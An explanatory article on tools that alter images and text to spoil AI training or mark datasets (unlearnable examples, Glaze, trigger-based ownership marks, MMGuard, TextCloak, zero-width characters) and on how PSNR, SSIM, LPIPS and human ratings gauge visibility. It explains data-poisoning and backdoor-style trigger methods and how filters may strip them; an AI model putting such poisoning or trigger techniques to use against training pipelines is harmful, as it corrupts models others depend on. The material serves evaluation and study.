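# Measuring whether protected images and text still look unaltered: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, perplexity and human ratings

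## What is protected data, and who should fail to notice the change?

Protected data means images or text that the owner has slightly altered before publishing, either to spoil them for training AI models or to leave a trace by which the owner can later show that someone trained on them. Companies and individuals who train AI models take much of their material from the open web, often without asking the people who made it. Those people have few other remedies. A lawsuit or a takedown notice comes after the training, and a file asking crawlers to keep out works only on crawlers that respect it. Researchers have therefore written tools that owners can use to alter their own work.

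The owner is still publishing for people. A selfie has to work as a profile picture, and an exam question has to keep its right answer. A protection tool therefore has to be tested both on how much it impairs the model and on how little it affects people, and a good result on one test is no evidence of a good result on the other. The effect on people also depends on who they are and what they are doing with the material.

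### Three kinds of protection

An unlearnable example is a training sample altered so that a model trained on it performs poorly on clean data. Training adjusts a model in proportion to its errors, so a sample that produces almost no error changes the model very little. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact by adding to each image a faint pattern of pixel changes, called a perturbation, that brings the error on that image close to zero. To find the pattern, the method repeatedly moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers a stand-in model's error and pulls back any value that passes a fixed limit, training the stand-in model a little in between. A model later trained on these images fits the pattern and learns little about the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained on clean images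 got 94.8% of the test photographs right. The same classifier trained on the altered images got 19.9%, where guessing would give 10%.

Those figures come from a training set altered in full. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, brought accuracy on the same photographs down from 92.1% to 12.8% with a method that takes far less computation. They also found that unlearnable examples cannot lower test accuracy much when only part of the data is perturbed. A lone owner can therefore hope to make their own images worthless as training data, but not to do much damage to a model that has plenty of other images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, describe the basic tension in the method: the change has to be large enough to spoil training, but large changes leave visible artifacts.

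Cloaks protect something narrower, an artist's style. Someone can imitate a living illustrator by training an image generator further on as few as 20 of the illustrator's pictures, which takes under 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) interferes with that extra training. An image generator contains a component that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. Glaze computes a small change to the artwork that shifts those numbers towards a different style, so a generator trained on cloaked pictures associates the wrong style with the artist's name. The group worked with professional artists and surveyed more than a thousand of them, and 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. This measures whether artists would tolerate the changes, rather than whether they would notice them. Shan and colleagues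 describe the cloaks as "barely perceptible", which implies that some people will notice them.

Marks that prove a model was trained on protected data leave that model working. In *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the owner picks one class of a labelled dataset and alters some of its samples, about 1% of the whole dataset. The owner first perturbs these samples to disable the features by which a model would normally recognise them, then adds a secret pattern, such as a faint texture in an image or an extra word in a sentence, and leaves the labels correct. A model trained on the dataset learns to connect the pattern with the class. Later the owner queries a suspect model with and without the pattern and tests statistically whether the pattern pushes the answers towards that class. Earlier schemes relied on wrong labels, which simple data cleaning can find.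 But *HoneyImage* (2025) lists visible marks among the weaknesses of this approach. For text, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes marks made of invisible characters, which the owner checks for by prompting the suspect model.

### The budget and the trigger

A digital colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The budget, ε, is the largest change a method may make to any of these numbers. With the usual budget of 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because programs rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. If δ is the altered image minus the original, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ.

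The rule caps the change to each number separately, so every number in the picture can move by the full 8 at once, and the cap is the same for gravel as for a clear sky. The limit is also less closely tied to eyesight than the literature suggests. Huang and colleagues adopted 8/255 because earlier research on adversarial attacks, which mislead trained models with doctored inputs, had treated changes of that size as imperceptible. Five years later, Liu, Chen and Zhang cited Huang and colleagues to justify the same figure. The limit is a convention passed from one group to the next, and whether people can see a given perturbation within it still has to be measured.

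Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so methods for protecting text limit how many words they change. Many insert a trigger, which consists of extra words or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text). A search procedure tries candidate words at each inserted position and keeps those that protect the text best. Because it selects words for their effect on a model, they tend to make little sense in context. Longer triggers generally give better protection but make the text read worse.

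### MMGuard and TextCloak

Two methods from 2026, by overlapping teams, illustrate both kinds of alteration. In May, *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presented MMGuard, which protects images that come with questions. It aims to spoil the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller collection) of large vision-language models, which take in an image and text together and reply in words. MMGuard perturbs the image within 8/255, inserts a short trigger of ordinary words into the question, and leaves the answer unchanged. It also steers the model's attention, the internal weighting of how much each part of the input affects each word of the reply, towards the trigger and the perturbed patches. The model learns to rely on these, but they are missing from the clean inputs it receives when someone uses it.

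Zhao and colleagues tested this on nine openly available models and six public question sets, including everyday street scenes, radiology images and scanned documents. The effect is modest when the owner does not know which model the scraper will train. For example, Google's Gemma-3-4B correctly answered 54.5% of questions about text in photographs before fine-tuning, 83.0% after fine-tuning on clean data and 75.5% after fine-tuning on protected data. The scraper therefore still got most of the improvement that clean data would have given.

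This invented example, made to MMGuard's rules, shows roughly what a visitor to the owner's website would see. The photograph shows a street with a parked van, a painted bicycle lane and a strip of blue sky. The original question is "Is there a bicycle lane to the right of the van?" and the answer is "Yes". In the released version, the sky is faintly mottled, but no colour value has changed by more than 8 steps. The question now reads "Is there a bicycle lane orchard to the right of the van ledger?" and the answer is still "Yes". The sky is a realistic place for the noise because, in one street picture that Zhao and colleagues analysed, protection drew the model's attention away from the bicycle lane and onto perturbed patches of sky.

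*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) covers text without pictures. It is intended for material published for people to read online, such as course notes or community answers, and for sensitive text, such as clinical records, that the owner must pass to third parties. A language model rewrites each question or instruction and leaves the answer unchanged. This rewriter was trained by trial and error. It produces several versions of the same batch of questions, and the training program briefly fine-tunes a stand-in model on each version, then tests that model on clean questions. The worse the stand-in model does, the higher the reward, with deductions for rewrites that drift from the original meaning or become less fluent.

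The six test sets cover school science, competition mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, programming and medical exams. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across them was 69.4% after fine-tuning on clean text and 51.7% after fine-tuning on protected text. Its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 37.7% on the science questions, but only from 38.5% to 34.5% in mathematics. In the published example of a rewrite, which comes from the mathematics set, TextCloak added the words "After locating the other endpoint" to a problem. These words sound natural there, unlike "orchard" and "ledger".

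### Four observers

Whether anyone notices these changes depends on who is looking and which versions they can see. Most readers and viewers of protected data see only the altered version and have no reason to suspect that an original exists. They will probably miss the mottled sky and the clause about the endpoint, but stumble over "orchard".

A reader who can compare the altered version with the original is much more likely to notice the change. The owner can always do this, and so can anyone who has found an older copy. The endpoint clause is obvious in a side-by-side comparison, however smoothly it reads.

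Legitimate users need the material for a task, such as a student answering a question or a doctor reading an X-ray. They can tolerate grain in the image or a stray word, but not the loss of the contrast that shows a fracture or the number a calculation needs. A change too subtle to arouse suspicion can still cause such a loss.

The last observer is an automatic filter, a program that a scraper runs to discard or repair bad items in the collected data. It checks character codes, duplicates and statistical scores, not how the page looks or reads to a person.

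Invisible characters produce the largest difference between what human readers notice and what the filter notices. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) explains that Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that have no width on the screen. *ExpShield*, by Liu, Tran and colleagues, uses them to stop language models from memorising web text word for word. In its example, a zero-width space is inserted into the word "language". The word looks the same even to a reader comparing both versions side by side, but for the older language model GPT-2 it goes from one token to four. A program that looks up character codes finds the added character immediately and can delete it.

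*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 130 invisible characters against reproductions of the cleaning procedures that developers commonly use for training text. The procedure behind the Pile, a large open text collection, removed seven of the characters, and the other procedures removed none. The characters get past many existing filters because those filters don't look for them, and a filter that did would remove them.

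*LexiMark* (2025) points out that random strings are easy for both readers and simple programs to spot. MMGuard's trigger has the opposite problem to the invisible character. It consists of whole dictionary words, so routine clean-up of capitals, punctuation and spacing leaves it largely in place, but a human reader will notice it.

How much a successful filter hurts the owner depends on why the data was altered. If a scraper finds and discards the marked 1% of a dataset, the owner loses the proof, but if it discards an unlearnable example, the owner has what they wanted, since nobody trains on it. Liu, Tran and colleagues make the same point about their own protected sentences. A filter does damage there if it strips the alteration and keeps the text.

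### Imperceptibility, naturalness and answerability

Each of the three human observers calls for a different property. Imperceptibility means that people cannot tell the altered version from the original even when they can compare the two. Naturalness means that the altered version, seen alone, looks or reads like ordinary material. Answerability means that a person can still answer the question or do the task in the material. Resistance to filters is separate from these properties because it concerns whether the protection survives, which researchers test by running the filters.

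Imperceptibility is the strictest of these requirements. If nobody can tell two versions apart, the altered one is as natural and as answerable as the original, though a blurred scan may not have been very natural or answerable to begin with. Naturalness and answerability don't guarantee imperceptibility, or each other. The endpoint clause is natural but clearly perceptible. The question about the van and the ledger reads badly, but most people could answer it. A fluent rewrite of an arithmetic problem that drops one of the quantities is natural but unanswerable.

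Owners may not need imperceptibility, the strictest property. Research on attacks had long required changes to be indistinguishable, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a real product or system that someone could attack only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. Attackers benefited from less conspicuous changes but usually didn't need undetectable ones. Much the same is true for owners. A website's visitors never see the original, so naturalness and answerability cover nearly everything that matters to them. Imperceptibility matters more to an artist who knows every brushstroke, or when a small change to a medical image could alter a diagnosis.

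The literature does not use separate names for these properties, and "stealthiness" causes the most confusion. For Tang and colleagues, it means that a marked dataset evades detection methods, which is a claim about filters. In the TextCloak study, it means that a text shows no sign of manipulation, which is close to naturalness. MMGuard uses it as a heading for both pixel comparisons with the original and ratings of how natural the result looks. Two methods can therefore both be called "stealthy" after passing entirely different tests.

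## What do PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure in a perturbed image?

Researchers who protect images use three full-reference metrics, which compare the altered image with the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the size of the changes to pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the numbers that a neural network computes from each image.

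Zhao and colleagues measured PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for MMGuard at a perturbation budget of 8/255. PSNR was between 34.48 and 34.69 dB, SSIM between 0.87 and 0.88, and LPIPS 0.11. They describe the distortion as minor, but experiments with people would be needed to test whether viewers agree. How informative each score could be depends on how it is calculated.

### PSNR: the size of the error

To compute PSNR, a program subtracts the original from the altered image, squares each difference, and averages the squares over every pixel and all three colour channels. The result is the mean squared error (MSE). Because of the squaring, one value that is off by 8 adds as much as 64 values that are off by 1. A logarithm then turns the error into decibels (dB):

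PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The 255 is the largest value a pixel can take. Higher scores mean a closer match. A black image compared with a white one scores 0 dB, and identical images have infinite PSNR because there is no error between them. Halving the change to every pixel raises PSNR by about 6 dB.

Within a budget of 8/255, PSNR is lowest when every value moves by the full 8 steps. The MSE is then 64, and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64) = 30.07 dB. Noise spread evenly between −8 and +8 has an MSE of 8²/3 = 21.33, which gives 34.84 dB. Ordinary image files store only whole numbers, and noise that takes each whole value from −8 to 8 equally often gives 34.33 dB.

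MMGuard's scores lie between those two figures for random noise and correspond to a typical change of 4.7 to 4.8 steps per value. Adding random numbers within the budget could have produced the same PSNR, so the score reflects little beyond the budget that Zhao and colleagues chose. They also compare MMGuard with a simpler version that perturbs the image without steering the model's attention, and conclude from the matching scores that the steering causes no observable loss of image quality. But two methods that both use most of the same budget could hardly have differed much in PSNR.

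The same pattern holds at other budgets. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods for stopping image generators from learning a face or an artist's style. The portraits in the test were 512 by 512 pixels. The table compares the reported scores with the two values that can be calculated from the budget alone.

| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | PSNR of evenly spread noise | Reported PSNR |
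|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.09 dB | 40.86 dB | 38.4–41.5 dB, Ye and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 30.07 dB | 34.84 dB | 34.48–34.69 dB, Zhao and colleagues |
| 16/255 | 24.05 dB | 28.82 dB | 27.1–29.0 dB, Ye and colleagues |

At a fixed budget, the eight methods have PSNR values within about 3 dB of each other. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers each method's PSNR by 10 to 14 dB.

PSNR also doesn't depend on how the changes in a perturbation are arranged, because shuffling them to random places leaves the MSE the same. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 steps gives 30.07 dB and leaves every edge and texture intact. Randomly adding 8 to or subtracting 8 from each value also gives 30.07 dB, but it covers the picture in grain.

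### SSIM: brightness, contrast and pattern

Zhou Wang and three co-authors introduced SSIM in 2004 to deal with cases like these. The program slides a small window over both images, usually 11 pixels wide, with more weight on the pixels near its centre. In each position it computes the mean of the original patch, μ₁, and of the altered patch, μ₂. It also computes their variances, σ₁² and σ₂², which measure how far the values spread around the mean, and their covariance, σ₁₂, which measures how far the two patches rise and fall together. Three terms follow from these numbers:

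luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure = (σ₁₂ + C₂/2) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₂/2)

Each term equals 1 when the patches match in that respect. A window's SSIM is the product of the three terms, and the image's score is the average over all windows. The constants keep the fractions stable in very dark or very flat patches. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are normally C₁ = (0.01 · 255)² = 6.50 and C₂ = (0.03 · 255)² = 58.52. The score can range from −1 to 1. Identical images score 1, and negative values arise only where the altered pattern reverses the original one.

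Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 8 steps leaves SSIM almost perfect but reduces PSNR to the lowest value an 8-step budget allows. In a patch with a mean of 120, SSIM's luminance term is 0.998, and its contrast and structure terms are exactly 1.

Noise has the opposite effect, and the size of that effect depends on the picture. Multiplying contrast by structure cancels part of each fraction and leaves

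contrast × structure = (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

The evenly spread noise from the PSNR example has a variance of 21.33 and averages to zero, so adding it leaves the luminance term at about 1. The noise is unrelated to the picture, so the covariance σ₁₂ stays equal to the original variance σ₁², while the variance of the altered patch grows by 21.33.

In a smooth patch with variance 4, such as clear sky, pixel values typically lie 2 steps from their mean. The perturbation raises the variance to 25.33, so the product of SSIM's contrast and structure terms is (8 + 58.52) / (4 + 25.33 + 58.52) = 66.52 / 87.85 = 0.76.

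In a rough patch such as gravel, with variance 400, the values typically lie 20 steps from their mean. The altered variance is 421.33, and the product is (800 + 58.52) / (400 + 421.33 + 58.52) = 858.52 / 879.85 = 0.98.

The noise is the same in both patches, so the PSNR is 34.84 dB in both. SSIM falls further in the sky because the noise is large compared with the sky's small original variation. Stronger noise widens the gap. At 16/255, SSIM drops to 0.44 in the sky patch and 0.91 in the gravel. The portraits that Ye and colleagues tested have a fair amount of smooth skin, and their SSIM fell from 0.93–0.97 at 4/255 to 0.60–0.69 at 16/255.

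Zhao and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.87 for one version of MMGuard. An image that is half sky and half gravel could have that average, and so could one with mild texture everywhere. The average does not distinguish a slight loss across the whole frame from a marked loss in the sky, where there is no texture to mask the grain.

The constants affect the score more than their role suggests. Without C₂, the sky patch would score 0.27 instead of 0.76. If a program receives values from 0 to 1 but is set for a range of 0 to 255, it inflates the score because the constant is then much larger than the other terms in the fraction. Such errors are hard to catch when studies don't report their SSIM settings.

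### LPIPS: distance inside a neural network

A neural network trained to recognize objects in photographs converts an image into layers of numbers. Each position in a layer has one number per channel, and each channel responds to some kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle in an early layer or something like fur in a later one. In 2018, Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring the difference between two images by the distance between their numbers in these layers.

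The program runs the original and the altered image through the same network and records the lists at several layers. It scales every list to length 1, subtracts the altered list from the original one, and multiplies the difference in each channel by a fixed weight. It then squares and adds the results, averages over all positions in the layer, and sums over the layers:

LPIPS = Σₗ meanₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ − gₗₚ) ‖²

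f and g are the scaled lists for the original and altered images at layer l and position p, w holds the weights, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication.

Suppose a position has only two channels, with values (3, 4) in the original and (4, 3) in the altered image. Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the differences are −0.2 and 0.2. With weights of 1 and 0.5 these become −0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.05. If the altered image had values of (6, 8), they would also scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the distance would be zero, because the LPIPS score depends on the mix of patterns at each position and not on their overall strength.

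To set the weights in LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues showed volunteers an original image patch with two distorted versions, asked which one was closer to the original, and fitted the weights to the answers. Identical images score 0, and lower is better. The formula sets no upper limit, though most pairs of photographs score below 1.

LPIPS has versions built on different networks, mainly AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. Each has its own layers and weights, so the same pair of images gets a different score from each. The software that Zhang's group released uses AlexNet by default, while many researchers who train image generators use the VGG version. Zhao and colleagues do not name the network they used for MMGuard's LPIPS of 0.11. That figure can be compared with the other LPIPS values in the same study, but any difference from another study's figure may come from the choice of network.

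LPIPS rises quickly with the perturbation budget. Among the eight methods that Ye and colleagues tested, it ranged from 0.064 to 0.121 at 4/255 and from 0.389 to 0.463 at 16/255. The ranking of the methods also changed, with MetaCloak going from the lowest LPIPS at 4/255 to the sixth lowest at 16/255. A claim that one method is less conspicuous than another therefore needs to include the budget.

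### Two methods at the same budget

MMGuard and random noise have almost the same PSNR because both use most of the budget. Other methods leave much of it unused. Jin, Li and Sun (2026) measured this in *VeilLens* while testing tools that keep AI models from working out where someone took a photograph. Two of the tools, GeoShield and MM-PGD, have the same perturbation limit of 8/255, but GeoShield perturbs the whole image, while MM-PGD perturbs only the regions on which scene-recognition networks rely most.

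On 100 street photographs of 2048 by 1024 pixels, LPIPS was 0.273 for GeoShield and 0.035 for MM-PGD. SSIM was 0.852 for GeoShield and 0.989 for MM-PGD, and PSNR was 34.16 dB and 45.51 dB. Jin and colleagues conclude that the perturbation budget poorly predicts how an image will look. They attribute the gap to the share of pixels each method altered, which was 99.3% for GeoShield and 61.3% for MM-PGD.

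Coverage explains only part of the 11.35 dB gap in PSNR. If both tools had changed each affected pixel by the same amount, the smaller coverage would have cut the mean squared error by a factor of 1.6 and raised PSNR by about 2 dB. The actual gap corresponds to a factor of nearly 14, so MM-PGD must also have changed each affected pixel by much less, typically under 2 steps per value against about 5 for GeoShield. The study is inconsistent about MM-PGD's limit, which one table gives as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the appendix gives as 8/255. The largest change Jin and colleagues measured was 0.035, or about 9 steps, which fits the appendix figure far better.

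GeoShield's PSNR is within half a decibel of MMGuard's, but its LPIPS is about two and a half times as high. The two studies used different images at different sizes, and may have computed LPIPS with different networks, so GeoShield's higher LPIPS doesn't establish that MMGuard's noise is less noticeable.

### "Above 30 dB" and "below 0.1"

One rule of thumb treats a PSNR above 30 dB as a sign that people cannot see the change, and another treats an LPIPS below 0.1 the same way.

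The 30 dB figure is familiar from image and video compression, where 8-bit pictures usually score between 30 and 50 dB. That range describes the typical output of compression programs and doesn't measure what people can see. JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, whereas a protection tool adds it, so errors with the same PSNR are not necessarily equally visible.

Every image perturbed within the customary budget of 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30.07 dB, whatever the method or picture, so a PSNR above 30 dB adds no evidence that the perturbation is invisible. If the noise is spread evenly across the allowed range, the 30 dB threshold corresponds to a budget of about 14/255. All eight methods that Ye and colleagues tested score below 30 dB at 16/255 and above it at 4/255, as the budgets alone would suggest.

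The LPIPS rule at least separates methods that share a budget. MM-PGD passes easily, GeoShield fails by a wide margin, and MMGuard just misses. At 4/255, six of Ye and colleagues' eight methods pass. However, the cutoff itself has little support. Zhang and colleagues fitted the LPIPS weights to judgements about which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. These judgements rank distortions but don't show when a change becomes visible. LPIPS scores also depend on the network, so an image that misses the cutoff by 0.01 with one version might pass with another.

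### Size, colour and averaging

Much of the calculation happens before the formula, and some of these choices move the scores by more than the differences between competing methods.

Resizing a perturbed image can change all three scores. Shrinking an image to half its width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels also averages the noise. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is unrelated, its variance falls to a quarter and PSNR rises by 6 dB, from 34.84 to 40.86 dB in the example above. In real perturbations, neighbouring pixels often have related values, so the gain is usually smaller. Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing images at their original resolution. Ye and colleagues resized their pictures before perturbing them, which also leaves the noise intact. SSIM and LPIPS also change with size because SSIM's window and the LPIPS network's filters span a fixed number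 of pixels, so they cover a smaller piece of the scene in a larger copy of the same picture.

PSNR and SSIM also depend on whether they are computed in colour or greyscale. Some programs first convert the image to greyscale, mixing the channels as 0.299 red, 0.587 green and 0.114 blue. If the noise differs independently between the channels, mixing cancels part of it and leaves 45% of the variance. PSNR then rises from 34.84 to 38.34 dB, and the sky patch's SSIM from 0.76 to 0.87, although the published image is the same. Noise that is identical in all three channels does not cancel, so the conversion doesn't raise the scores.

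Averaging within one image can hide a large local change. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, a program that finds text in a photograph and blurs it to make it unreadable altered only 0.5% of the pixels. It had the best scores of all the tools they measured, with a PSNR of 47.66 dB, an SSIM of 0.997 and an LPIPS of 0.006.

Averages over many images can also mislead. If one image has an MSE of 1 and another an MSE of 64, the mean of their PSNRs is 39.10 dB, but averaging the errors before converting to PSNR gives 33.01 dB. A few badly affected images can also dominate a mean. Images edited with Jin and colleagues' own tool, which repaints the clues to a location, had a mean SSIM of 0.92 and a median of 0.95, and a mean LPIPS of 0.11 and a median of 0.07, mostly because some pictures needed large areas repainted. Zhao and colleagues' single averages for MMGuard do not show whether street scenes,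 radiology images and scanned pages came out equally well.

### What newer scores add

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours, which colour scientists adjusted so that equal values correspond roughly to equally noticeable differences. It gives one value per pixel, and researchers choose how to combine them. Ye and colleagues took the square root of the sum of the squared values, so doubling an image's width and height with the same noise would double their total. They report totals of 863 to 1,263 at 4/255. Dividing these by 512, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical difference per pixel of 1.7 to 2.5. At 16/255 the typical difference is 6.7 to 8.6.

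DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), introduced in 2020, applies an SSIM-like formula to the layers of a VGG network. For each channel, it compares the average response over the whole image to describe texture, and measures the correlation between the two response maps to describe structure. Replacing a stretch of grass with a similar one therefore has little effect on the score. Adding grain to a smooth sky has a larger effect because it changes the texture.

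FLIP and ColorVideoVDP are based on models of human vision. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), FLIP estimates the differences a person perceives when flipping between two images on a screen, which is close to the situation of an owner who has both versions. Lower scores are better. ColorVideoVDP models sensitivity to brightness, colour and movement, and accounts for the display and viewing conditions. Its maximum score of 10 means no visible difference.

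These scores can rank images differently from the older ones. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 25 settings of tools that hide an identifying code in a picture. TrustMark-Q at its normal strength beat WAM at double strength on PSNR (42.1 against 39.4 dB), SSIM, LPIPS and FLIP, but WAM scored higher on ColorVideoVDP (9.88 against 9.48). Part of the disagreement may arise because they averaged the three older scores over 85 images, FLIP over 60 and ColorVideoVDP over only 32.

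In *MT-Mark*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) got mixed results when they compared their own code-hiding method with an older one, MBRS, on everyday photographs. MBRS scored better on PSNR (39.21 against 38.10 dB) and SSIM (0.982 against 0.973). MT-Mark scored better on LPIPS, where lower is better (0.0085 against 0.018), and on ColorVideoVDP (9.88 against 9.70). Ge and colleagues argue that the older scores miss small shifts in colour, and they treat ColorVideoVDP as the better guide. However, their training procedure directly minimised LPIPS along with the mean squared error, so MT-Mark's low LPIPS is weak evidence that its images look better. Its lead on ColorVideoVDP is more informative because that score played no part in the training.

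## When do image scores disagree with what people see?

When two scores rank the same images differently, researchers have to ask people what they see, because a third score doesn't settle the disagreement. In the four main tests, viewers grade an alteration beside the original, try to tell the two versions apart, look for flaws in a single image, or say whether they would publish the altered version. An alteration can pass one of these tests and fail another.

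### Four ways of asking

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied side-by-side grading, a method from television engineering, to adversarial images, whose perturbations resemble those of protection tools. They cropped twelve photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and altered each one with six attack methods at five strengths, which gave 360 images. After checking their eyesight and colour vision, the researchers had eighteen viewers grade the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The viewers knew that the original was always on the left, and they graded the altered image on the right from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

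Fezza and colleagues then measured how closely 18 scores followed the average grades. The table shows the results for five of them. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the last column is based only on the order in which each score ranks the images.

| Score | Correlation with the grades | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
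| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 (root of the summed squared changes) | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L∞ (largest change to any value) | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Of the 18 scores, MAD, which accounts for how texture hides faint errors, did best. L∞, the quantity that the budget ε limits, did worst. This makes sense because L∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel, which can be the same whether a method alters one pixel or all of them. LPIPS was not among the 18 scores.

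PSNR's high correlation depends on the range of images tested. The researchers chose distortion strengths from imperceptible to very annoying, and over such a range almost any measure of total error rises as the damage becomes obvious. Even a count of altered pixels reached a correlation of 0.885. Protection tools with the same budget may differ by only 1 or 2 dB in PSNR, and a high correlation over the whole range doesn't show that viewers would notice such a small difference.

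In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested whether people could tell photographs from altered copies. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for a second, then had to say whether the two images were the same or different. Each test pair consisted of a photograph and a copy altered by one of seven attack methods at one of three strengths. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and measured perceptibility as the share of "different" answers. As a control, they included pairs of identical images, which participants called different only 4.1% of the time.

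LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with perceptibility, better than SSIM or L2. Even an untrained network gave distances that matched people's answers better than L2 did. However, the 0.94 was calculated from about 21 pairs of averages, the mean LPIPS and mean perceptibility for each of the seven methods at each strength. Averaging removes the differences between individual images, so the correlation is good evidence that LPIPS can separate a conspicuous method from a subtle one, but much weaker evidence that it can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph.

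Google uses a true forced-choice test, in which viewers must pick out the altered image, to check the watermarks it hides in pictures generated by its AI models. The watermarks let a detector later recognise where the pictures came from. They do nothing to stop training, but they pose the same measuring problem as protected data because they are also small pixel changes that people are not supposed to notice. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two protocols, one for the development team and one for outside raters.

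Team members see the original and the marked image side by side in random order, can zoom in, and try to identify the marked one. The team aims for 50% correct answers, give or take 10 points. Someone who saw the mark in one image out of five and guessed on the rest would get 60% right, so a score within that range can still mean that some marks are visible. But the test is strict, because the developers know what the marks of each model version look like and many of the test images are ones they found difficult to mark. As the marks became fainter, the team let members abstain, so the 50% baseline then applies only to the images on which they made a choice.

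Outside raters look for artifacts in one image at a time, with or without the mark. This is closer to how visitors to a website see images, with no original for comparison. The images come from hundreds of prompts in many categories. Raters first study examples of flaws caused by the mark and by the image generator, and dummy items check that they are paying attention. Because the generator also makes mistakes, the researchers compare how often raters report artifacts in marked and unmarked images. If the difference is not statistically significant, they conclude that the mark is invisible, though having fewer ratings makes a real difference harder to detect. By this measure, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners had the least visible effect of the marking tools compared.

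The rule would be harder to pass for protected photographs, because camera images have few artifacts to hide any grain that a protection tool adds.

Asking people whether they would publish an altered image is the most lenient test. The 92% approval figure for Glaze comes from such a question. Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three randomly chosen pairs of original and cloaked artwork, and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website in place of the original. They controlled the cloak's strength with a limit on LPIPS. At a limit of 0.03, 94.3% of the artists were willing or very willing, and at 0.05 slightly over 92% were. At 0.2, where the cloak is plainly visible, 32.8% still accepted it.

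In written comments, many artists explained that the theft of their style was so damaging that they would give up some image quality to prevent it. More than 80% already put visible watermarks on their online work or posted it at low resolution. Their answers therefore reflect both how visible the cloak is and how much they stand to lose. An owner of holiday photographs might refuse an alteration that a professional illustrator would accept. Artists judged the protection successful 93.3% of the time at 0.05 and 96.1% at 0.2, so the visible cloak gained them little.

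The laboratory and crowdsourcing studies found that some scores follow human judgement closely on average. The more recent work from Google and Meta is about the images on which the scores fail. These failures have several causes.

### Flat areas and texture

People notice an error in a clear sky more readily than the same error in foliage. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pixel Seal*, Meta's report on its own watermarking model, that mean squared error treats the two the same. PSNR does too, because it is calculated from that error. SSIM does better. In the earlier example, identical noise gave 0.76 in a sky patch and 0.98 in gravel, but averaging the scores over the whole picture hides this difference.

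Scanned pages, which are among the images MMGuard protects, are an extreme case of this disagreement. A white pixel already has the maximum value of 255, so a perturbation can only darken it. If a program adds uniform random noise of up to 8 steps in either direction and caps values at 255, about half of the noise on blank paper disappears. That halves the mean squared error there and raises PSNR from 34.84 to 37.85 dB. The score improves even though blank paper has no texture to hide the remaining grey specks.

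Pixel Seal multiplies its mark by a map of just-noticeable differences, which estimates how much each pixel can change without people seeing it. The map's values are high along edges and low in smooth regions, so little of the mark remains in areas such as sky. A protection tool could do the same, but its protection would probably be weaker. Gowal and colleagues found that demanding high quality on images with little structure makes their mark less robust overall, and in the one street picture that Zhao and colleagues analysed, MMGuard had drawn the model's attention to the perturbed patches of sky.

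### Waves and blotches

Viewers notice orderly patterns more easily than random grain with the same total error. The eye is most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of the visual field (about the width of a little finger at arm's length). On an ordinary monitor, pixel-sized noise is much finer than this, and neighbouring specks partly cancel out.

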